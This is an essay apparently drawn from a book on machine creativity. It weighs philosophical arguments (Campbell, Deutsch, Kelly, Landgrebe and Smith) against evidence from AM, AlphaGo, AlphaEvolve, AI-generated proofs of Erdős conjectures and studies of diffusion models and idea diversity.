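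The line between exploring and transforming depends on how we describe the space of ideas. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out in 2006 that changing the rules of a style amounts to exploring a larger space made up of sets of rules. If a style has 20 rules and a composer can keep or drop each one, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible styles, each with many possible pieces. So transformation requires a much larger search, but engineers don't have to invent a new kind of process for it.

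### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all creative thought is a search of this kind, in which the mind produces a variety of ideas and keeps the good ones. He called this process blind variation and selective retention. An idea is blind to the extent that its creator produced it without being guided by knowledge of how useful it would be. A blind search can still be systematic rather than random, as when someone who has lost a ring in a field searches it strip by strip without knowing which strip the ring is in.

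Campbell reasoned that existing knowledge can guide people only up to its limits, and that any real gain beyond them must have come from guesses that nobody could have known would work.

The usual objection to the theory that creative guesses are blind is that people's guesses are guided. Psychologists sometimes ask people to find one word that goes with "french", "car" and "shoe". People think of words that go with "shoe", such as "lace", "box" and "horn", rather than going through the dictionary, and soon see that "horn" fits all three. In other experiments, people who had to invent an animal drew creatures much like real ones. Blind guessing would surely have produced stranger drawings.

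Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who developed Campbell's account, replies that blindness comes in degrees. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula knows in advance that it will work, so that process isn't blind at all. Letting one's mind wander is much blinder. The word puzzle falls in between. A solver who knows English can narrow the search to words that go with "shoe", but has to try them to find out which also fit "car" and "french".

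Simonton has also put the idea into a formula:

creativity of an idea = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the person would have produced the idea at once, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much they knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1.

| Idea (made-up values) | p | u | v | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
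| An unlikely hunch that works | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| An unlikely hunch that fails | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula makes blind ideas more creative by definition, so it can't be evidence that creative people think blindly. Simonton's studies of careers are better evidence. He found that creators tended to do their best work in the periods when they produced the most, as one would expect if they couldn't tell beforehand which works would succeed. But good health or a generous patron could also raise both the number of works and their quality.

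Simonton once modelled the account on Darwinian evolution but later dropped the comparison as misleading. Campbell's further answer to the objection about guidance was that whatever guides a guess is itself the product of earlier blind trials, made by the person or by their ancestors. Trained networks fit that history poorly, because gradient descent, without blindly trying alternatives, can give a network knowledge that guides its later guesses.

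If creative thought is variation followed by selection, it seems that engineers can build it, since a program can do both. They have built searches of this form, such as AlphaEvolve's search for better programs.

But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the account doesn't explain how people narrow down the possible ideas. If only one idea in a trillion were any good, a person who considered one per second would need about 32,000 years to get through a trillion. People do have good ideas within a lifetime, so their success must depend mostly on whatever narrows the possibilities. Someone who accepts the account has less reason to think creativity is beyond machines, but still doesn't know what to build. Selecting good ideas is no easier when nobody can write an automatic test for them.

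### Deutsch's case against training

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, is certain that machines can be creative, but he thinks that the lack of a test rules out training altogether. In *Creative blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues from the universality of computation that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate anything that the laws of physics make an object do, in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what it does. Deutsch told Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that as hardware, brains and computers differ only in speed and memory. The argument establishes that a suitable program exists, but not that anyone can find it or has the resources to run it.

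Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that no method extracts explanations from data. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations.

Programmers can normally say what a correct output would be. For example, a program that converts temperatures should turn 100 °C into 212 °F. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that there is "no fixed, testable criterion" of success for a program that has to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. If the programmers listed the acceptable explanations, they would already have created them, and the program would have nothing new to add.

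He concludes that engineers will have to stop defining an objective and training programs to meet it. He illustrates the problem with chess programs, which engineers improved by increasingly restricting the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A thinking machine might instead decide mid-game to play the most interesting move, or to invent a different game. It would create its own objectives and revise them as it went.

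On this view, engineers first need a theory of how creativity works. In Sana's 2025 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that he saw no sign of one. He was waiting for a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is, rather than for a sign in a machine. He finds language models very useful and thinks he may write twice as fast with them, but he called their direction "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to artificial general intelligence.

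Deutsch expects the theory of creativity to be short. He argues that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for doing so must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. About 35 million single letters differ, which at 2 bits each comes to less than 9 megabytes. But those letters alter a brain that grows from instructions in the rest of the genome, much as a small correction can transform a large program, and engineers don't have the equivalent of those other instructions.

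The argument also requires creativity to be all or nothing. Patel asked Deutsch about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch answered that cats inherit very sophisticated programs that cope with situations no cat has met before. He said this has nothing to do with creativity, whereas telling a story round a campfire does. Someone who thinks the cat and the storyteller differ only in degree will be less sure that a single idea separates them.

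### Copying a campfire

Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it let people learn skills from one another, not because it let them invent things. To make a fire, for example, an early human had to cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it, among other steps. A learner who merely repeated the movements would fail when the wood was a different shape, so learners had to guess what each step was for.

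His evidence is that early humans invented very little. If invention had been the advantage, one invention would have led to the next and progress would have been rapid. But tools hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so in a typical generation nobody benefited from progress and selection couldn't have favoured it. He adds that the cultures that lasted were those that people copied faithfully, which meant teaching children not to try anything new.

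Slow progress is weaker evidence than Deutsch claims. A better way to track a wounded animal or settle a quarrel leaves nothing for archaeologists to find, and it could have helped its inventor even if nobody else learned it. Small groups may also have lost inventions before anyone could build on them.

If he is right, though, his own account of how creativity evolved weakens his case against training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. Copying useful skills helped them do so, and minds that could think about anything were a by-product. Selection therefore produced creativity without ever testing people's creativity or their explanations. Engineers may not need such a test either, if they can find a task at which creative minds do better. Training has already produced abilities that aren't specified in the objective, such as arithmetic in language models.

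Deutsch also treats the training objective as if it had to become the finished system's goal. That is true of a chess program that searches for checkmate every time it runs, but evolution selected for reproduction, and people often decide not to have children.

He doesn't deny that repeating evolution could work. He considers evolving a thinking program from ape-like ones in a virtual world, but objects that this would cause vast suffering. It would also take an enormous amount of computation, if Cotra's estimate is anywhere near right. So evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a process with a fixed criterion can't produce creative minds, but it isn't evidence that predicting text, or any other objective engineers now use, is enough to produce them.

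Even without a complete test or a list of right answers, a program can reject any theory of dark matter that contradicts itself or mispredicts the rotation of galaxies. Many bad theories would survive, and Deutsch could fairly say that the creative work lies in choosing among the theories that remain.

### Searching without an objective

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the objective from an evolutionary search for small neural networks that could steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious objective, finishing as close to the exit as possible, backfires in a maze with dead ends because robots stuck behind a wall near the exit score best, while a robot that sets off along the correct but roundabout route scores badly.

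Their method, novelty search, ignores the exit. It scores each robot by how far its finishing point is from the nearest finishing points of other robots, including some from earlier generations:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

Novelty search scores a robot by the average distance from where it stops to the k nearest points where other robots have stopped. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 2. A robot that reaches an empty corridor, 20, 22 and 24 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores 22 and is far more likely to have offspring. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when robots were scored by their distance from the exit.

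The result supports Deutsch's suspicion of objectives, and so does the failure of Picbreeder's own algorithm to find simple versions of its pictures when given them as targets. But novelty search is an ordinary program that Lehman and Stanley wrote without a theory of creativity, so engineers can give up a fixed objective without waiting for such a theory.

Lehman and Stanley still had to decide which differences between robots counted, and they chose differences in where the robots finished. The maze walls also helped by limiting where the robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep earning high scores by wandering off in new directions, and the search rarely found the exit. The range of possible ideas has no such limit, and nobody knows how to measure the distance between two explanations. A program that looked only for new explanations would mostly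 find nonsense, which is the problem of value that Boden described.

Deutsch has accepted one test that a trained system could in principle pass. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of combining quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The choice of problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. If engineers produced such a system by training, they would refute his claim that they must give up training, even if nobody had yet written a theory of creativity.

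### When a community decides

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, argues in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) that an innovation is creative only if some community eventually accepts it. For example, a concert that Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot. Later musicians took up his methods, which now appear in film scores and jazz, and so he changed what people understand music to be.

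Kelly grants that engineers could easily build a program that alters its own rules and writes music as strange as Schoenberg's. But listeners also heard in Schoenberg's music a vision of what the world should be. Kelly thinks they couldn't hear a program's music that way once they knew an algorithm had produced it. Go is different because a strategy is good if it wins, whoever thought of it. He accepts that a program can be creative in this limited sense, without changing anyone's idea of what is good.

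One reply is that a community accepts a work only after the thinking that produced it is over. Schoenberg's thinking as he composed would have been the same if a fire had destroyed the scores before anybody heard them. Kelly can keep the word "creative" for work that a community has accepted, but then he is describing how the work was received, while an engineer who wants to reproduce human thought has to reproduce the thinking that produced the work.

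Kelly thinks listeners would be right to refuse because the machine only follows an algorithm. If Deutsch is right about universality, a program could do everything Schoenberg's brain did, and it is hard to see why the same music should lose its meaning. Kelly rejects the view that a mind is a set of computations, and his argument about music works only if he is right about that. He concedes that people may come to credit machines with creativity, but he thinks they would be denigrating themselves.

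He makes a separate argument about mathematics. Proving something means proving it to someone, he says, so a machine's output isn't a proof if experts can't follow it, and if they can, the machine hasn't massively surpassed them. But following a proof can be far easier than finding it, just as checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 is easier than finding the two factors of 8,051. A machine could be far better than any mathematician at finding proofs and still produce only proofs that mathematicians can read.

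Kelly does not rule out such a machine. He says that other physicists had written down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, and that Einstein gets the credit because he understood what the equations meant and could convince others. Kelly thinks a machine that could persuade physicists as well as Einstein did would be comparably creative, and that we would have to treat it as we treat a human being.

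## Discoveries made by machines as evidence of creativity

Creative ideas have to be new and valuable, and programs have found Go moves, algorithms and proofs that experts value and had not thought of. But people always supplied something, such as the question, the rules or a way to score answers, and in some cases they may have supplied the idea as well.

### Rules of thumb for mathematics

Lenat, who later started Cyc, made the best-known early attempt to write down how people discover things. In the mid-1970s he wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics and stored each concept as a short Lisp program. Lenat gave it about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and a few hundred rules of thumb called heuristics. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, some heuristics suggested topics, experiments and hypotheses, while others judged how useful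 and interesting the results were. AM repeatedly took the most promising task from a list, carried it out, and added any good concept to its stock.

Lenat's program AM reached multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. These ideas were new to the program, but mathematicians already knew them. Lenat knew them too when he wrote the program's rules for what counted as interesting, so it's hard to tell how much of the discovery was his.

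AM then stalled because its heuristics suited sets better than the new fields it opened up, and it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for those fields. Lenat had expected to fix this easily by having the program explore heuristics as one more subject, but that proved much harder than exploring mathematics.

Part of the reason is that Lisp has mathematical roots, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. For example, a program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing them item by item. If the step that compares items is removed, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which amounts to testing whether two numbers are equal. A heuristic written in Lisp is longer and less closely related to the structure of the language, so a small change usually ruins it.

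For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat therefore designed a language in which small changes to heuristics were more likely to make sense. Lenat (1983) reports results in eight areas, including number theory and the design of three-dimensional chips and naval fleets. In 1981 a fleet that he and Eurisko designed won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. The fleet had to beat other players under the game's rules, which makes the win better evidence than AM's rediscoveries. But Lenat had sifted Eurisko's ideas between runs, and he credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program.

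Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians that had seemed likely after Lenat's program AM never appeared. A discovery program builds later concepts from earlier ones, so the language in which it represents them has to keep fitting the subject as the subject grows, and a person who designs that language in advance can't foresee what it will have to express. Lenat concluded that his programs needed far more knowledge, and the labour of entering it for Eurisko led him to start Cyc. Training a neural network avoids the problem of a language fixed in advance, because the network's way of representing a problem changes as it learns.

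### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players rarely put one so early. Commentators found the move very strange. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo worked. People specified the rules and the objective of winning, and supplied about 30 million positions from human games. One network learned to predict the moves people had made, and then improved by playing against copies of itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations.

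David Silver, who led the project, said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. Self-play and search led AlphaGo to choose the move even though it was unlikely based on the human games in its training data, so it was not imitating those games. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, was about as improbable by AlphaGo's estimate, so a person could still find a good move that the program rated as unlikely.

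AlphaGo's move is evidence against the claim that a trained system can only rearrange what people have already done, at least where the system can test its own attempts millions of times. It doesn't show that AlphaGo could have ideas about anything except Go. The rules of Go determine who wins, but one win can't show how much a single move contributed.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess and other games, learned from self-play alone. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had learned chess concepts that people didn't know, and whether people could learn them. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the corresponding concept from examples and AlphaZero's games expressed that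 concept better than human games did.

They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first tried the positions themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved, but four people are too few to measure how much the lessons helped, and practice alone can raise a score. Still, the study, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025, is evidence that AlphaZero had found general ideas as well as good individual moves. People could also understand its ideas once somebody had extracted them.

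### A language model in place of mutation

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies selection to computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the inputs a person must supply include a description of the problem in ordinary language and a starting program, usually a naive solution. The person also writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs and scores each candidate program.

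Suppose the task is to place five points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The evaluator runs a program and measures the smallest distance between the five points it returns. The starting program might space the points evenly along one side, which scores 0.25. AlphaEvolve puts that program and some instructions into a prompt, and a language model proposes a change, such as spacing the points along the diagonal instead. The new program scores 0.35, so AlphaEvolve adds it to the database. Later prompts include this program, and the language model might then propose putting one point in each corner and one in the middle, which scores 0.71.

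According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs that rank near the top enter the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety, because a mediocre program may lead to a good one later. It can run several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation. But the model reads the program and generates a change that programmers or mathematicians might try, rather than a random one. Turing had wanted the experimenter to do the same for his child machine. Much of AlphaEvolve's advantage over a genetic algorithm therefore comes from what people had written about programming and mathematics.

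Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported the first results from AlphaEvolve. The best known was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7, or 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

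Anyone can check the matrix result by multiplying out the formulas, but outsiders have to trust Google's report that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Other groups have had similar success with the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

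All of this depends on the evaluator. If the one in the example did not check that the points lay inside the square, a program could get an arbitrarily high score by spreading them farther apart. "Intentmaking and Sensemaking" reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can therefore do much of the work of coming up with ideas, but only after people have found an exact way to recognise a good one.

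### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

In mathematics, a proof can provide that test. The proof assistant Lean checks each step of a proof written in its formal language, so nobody has to write a separate scorer for each problem. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

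An early claim shows why the details are important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were listed as "open" on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

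Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did solve one. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Mathematicians generally believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose, not specially trained for mathematics, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper to explain it. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

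A company that announces only its successes doesn't reveal how often its models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a fairer test of five models, run for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human help. The models could search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

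GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. At $300 an attempt, each solution cost about $10,000, counting failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three other conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
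| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These extra attempts brought the total cost above $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, solved nothing.

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, since their 16 possible selections add up to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be when the set has n members. He conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

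largest number ÷ 2ⁿ = 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set

largest number ÷ 2ⁿ = 7/16 = 0.44 for the second

The best general construction before 2026 brought this fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that large enough sets can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the conjecture is false. Lean checked the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Astra. Bloom then reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

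Since the conjectures were open, Astra couldn't have copied a finished solution. But it may have combined known techniques, as human mathematicians often do. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small adjustment that everyone had missed. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known methods. Experts will need time to decide how much of the new proofs is original.

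### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

The manuscripts belong to 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. A spokesperson quoted in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* said that nearly every result came from one agent that received a single instruction, although some took several tries. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes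 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions exceptions, including a result about the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability.

If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded on at most 9% of the problems. This figure is rough because some groups contain partial results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would allow a better estimate.

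The checking is incomplete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or fixable, but thinks some may contain serious mistakes.

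A Lean proof can also differ from its accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports Hansen's view that the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

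Experts disagree about the quality of the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the papers he looked at did better at citing other authors.

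The number theorist Dongryul Kim, an early user of the model, said that its proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed some technical difficulties from his own research, even though he can't follow the proof. Nobody had finished checking it, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. In human mathematics, true and useful results usually also give people new ways to think, but Kim's experience suggests that a result can be true and useful before it does so.

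### Who had the idea

Credit for a result can be unclear even after the result has been fully checked. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The dispute doesn't affect the proof's validity, because Lean checks the steps of a proof regardless of their source, but it matters a great deal to whether the model was creative.

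The most impressive claim so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line Lean proof on 20 November 2026, with a fuller account of who did what than earlier claims had. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

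Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people had built, but people who prove theorems also rely on structures built by others. On Alpöge's account, Claude supplied much of the invention, which is strong evidence that a trained system can have valuable new ideas about a question somebody else asked.

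Finding a question may be harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark doesn't measure this, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Some of the questions answered in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested the model had posed them itself. Infobae says OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model met part of Deutsch's test, which requires choosing the problem and being able to explain the choice.

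### Where a diffusion model's new images come from

Nobody can yet trace Astra's proofs to particular features of the network. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli came close to tracing a simpler kind of novelty to such features.

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with pure noise and removing it a little at a time. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs, and the network learns to estimate the clean images. Puzzlingly, a network that did this perfectly would never produce anything new. The best possible estimate always moves towards the training photographs, so the process would end by reproducing one of them.

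Kamb and Ganguli explain the new images by two limits built into the architecture. The network is local, meaning that it computes the colour of each pixel from only a small patch around it. It also applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Convolutional networks like LeCun's digit reader have both limits. These limits prevent the network from reaching the perfect solution, so it assembles each picture from patches of different training images.

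If the training set contained only two images, one completely black and one completely white, a perfect network would always produce one or the other. A local network processes each area separately, turning it black where the noise happens to be darker and white where it is lighter. The result is a pattern of black and white blobs that was never in the training set. Neighbouring patches have to match because they overlap, but distant patches can differ.

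Kamb and Ganguli used these two constraints to derive formulas that predict the picture a network will draw from a given sample of noise, without training the network. For small networks that use only convolution, the predictions closely matched the pictures the networks actually drew, with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also explains the familiar mistake of drawing too many fingers on a hand. A network can make this mistake when it works out each area separately, without information about the whole hand.

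The novelty in these pictures is emergent in that nobody specified it, but it can now be predicted and explained. It is also modest, close to what Boden calls combinational creativity. The theory's predictions matched less well for networks with attention, which can relate distant parts of an image. Commercial image generators use attention and follow written instructions, so the theory doesn't explain everything they produce. It does show that a network can produce new things because it falls short of its objective, so Deutsch is wrong to expect the output of training to stay within what the objective describes.

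### Original ideas that resemble one another

Famous successes are a biased sample, so researchers have also compared ordinary ideas from people and models under controlled conditions. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing and a language model to write proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals were the model's, rated its ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas.

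The advantage didn't last once people tried the ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal, and new reviewers assessed the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. An idea can seem more original on paper because its author hasn't thought about why it won't work. Reviewers who only read proposals can judge an idea's novelty but have to guess at its value.

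Si and colleagues also found that when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same problem across models. When they asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all of the 1,250 answers were variations on two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. Different companies train their models on much the same text. They then tune them towards answers that most people like, which probably narrows the range further.

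A thousand people would also produce many rivers, so this result alone doesn't show that models are less varied than people. An experiment with human writers is more informative. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with its help as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

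This similarity handicaps any search that works by variation and selection, because such a search can select only from the variants it produces. If a model answers the same way every time, a thousand tries add little. However, after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought Astra's six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of conjecture 126 also contained three. Even if most models compare time to a river, one model can evidently take different routes when a problem is long and hard.

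## Arguments that engineering cannot reproduce evolved cognition

Programs have proved open conjectures, but some critics think they can show that engineers cannot reproduce human thought, whatever programs go on to achieve. A critic may deny that a machine can ever perform as well as a person, that it can behave or think as a person does, or that it can be an agent with goals of its own. These claims are different, since a machine with no goals of its own could still outperform people at most work.

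### Minds as complex systems

The boldest denial concerns performance. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, claim that engineers can't build a machine with even an insect's intelligence. They borrow their standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

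1. An intelligent agent has to cope with an open environment, which is full of complex systems such as weather, traffic and other animals.
2. Engineers can build such an agent only with an adequate mathematical model, which they either write themselves or obtain by training.
3. Mathematics can't model complex systems adequately.
4. So engineers can't build an intelligent agent.

The mind is also a complex system, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) emphasizes this more.

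A complex system, in the sense used here, changes with its surroundings and gains new variables, as when a child learns to swim. It is also non-ergodic, which means that the average over many cases can differ from what happens to one case over time. A steam engine is complicated but not complex, because it behaves in much the same way wherever it is and the same few variables always describe it.

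Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins exactly half the time loses about 5% a round:

average growth = (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

growth for one typical player = √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949

If everyone starts with $100, the expected amount after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but someone who wins 50 of those rounds ends up with 52 cents. The problem is worse in real complex systems, where the odds are unknown and keep changing. Training makes a network's error small on the examples it has seen. Learning theory guarantees a small error on later examples only if they come from the same source in the same proportions, which an open environment doesn't ensure.

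Premise 2 is the weak point. Nobody has an adequate model of the mind, but training doesn't require one. Nielsen's digit reader contains no model of the hands or brains that wrote the digits. It only had to learn which labels go with which images. Landgrebe and Smith reply that recordings of a complex system's past behaviour never represent its future behaviour. But that shifts their claim from modelling a mind to whether a network can generalise from examples to new situations, and the lack of a guarantee that it will doesn't show that it can't.

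People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they accept that a physical object does this, even though nobody gave it a complete model of its surroundings. They therefore need a further reason why a trained network couldn't do the same.

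In reply to Deutsch's argument from universality, they say that an exact simulation of a brain would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of someone's brain, but training doesn't copy brains. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so couldn't forecast an open environment. But a person also follows only one path and can't forecast the environment, so a simulation that did as well as one person would be enough.

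Some of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions have turned out badly. In 2021 they thought that machines could not learn to hold real conversations, but language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They also used a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco as an example of an agent facing situations that no training data could cover. Waymo's taxis have carried paying passengers there without a driver since 2023, although staff can advise the cars remotely.

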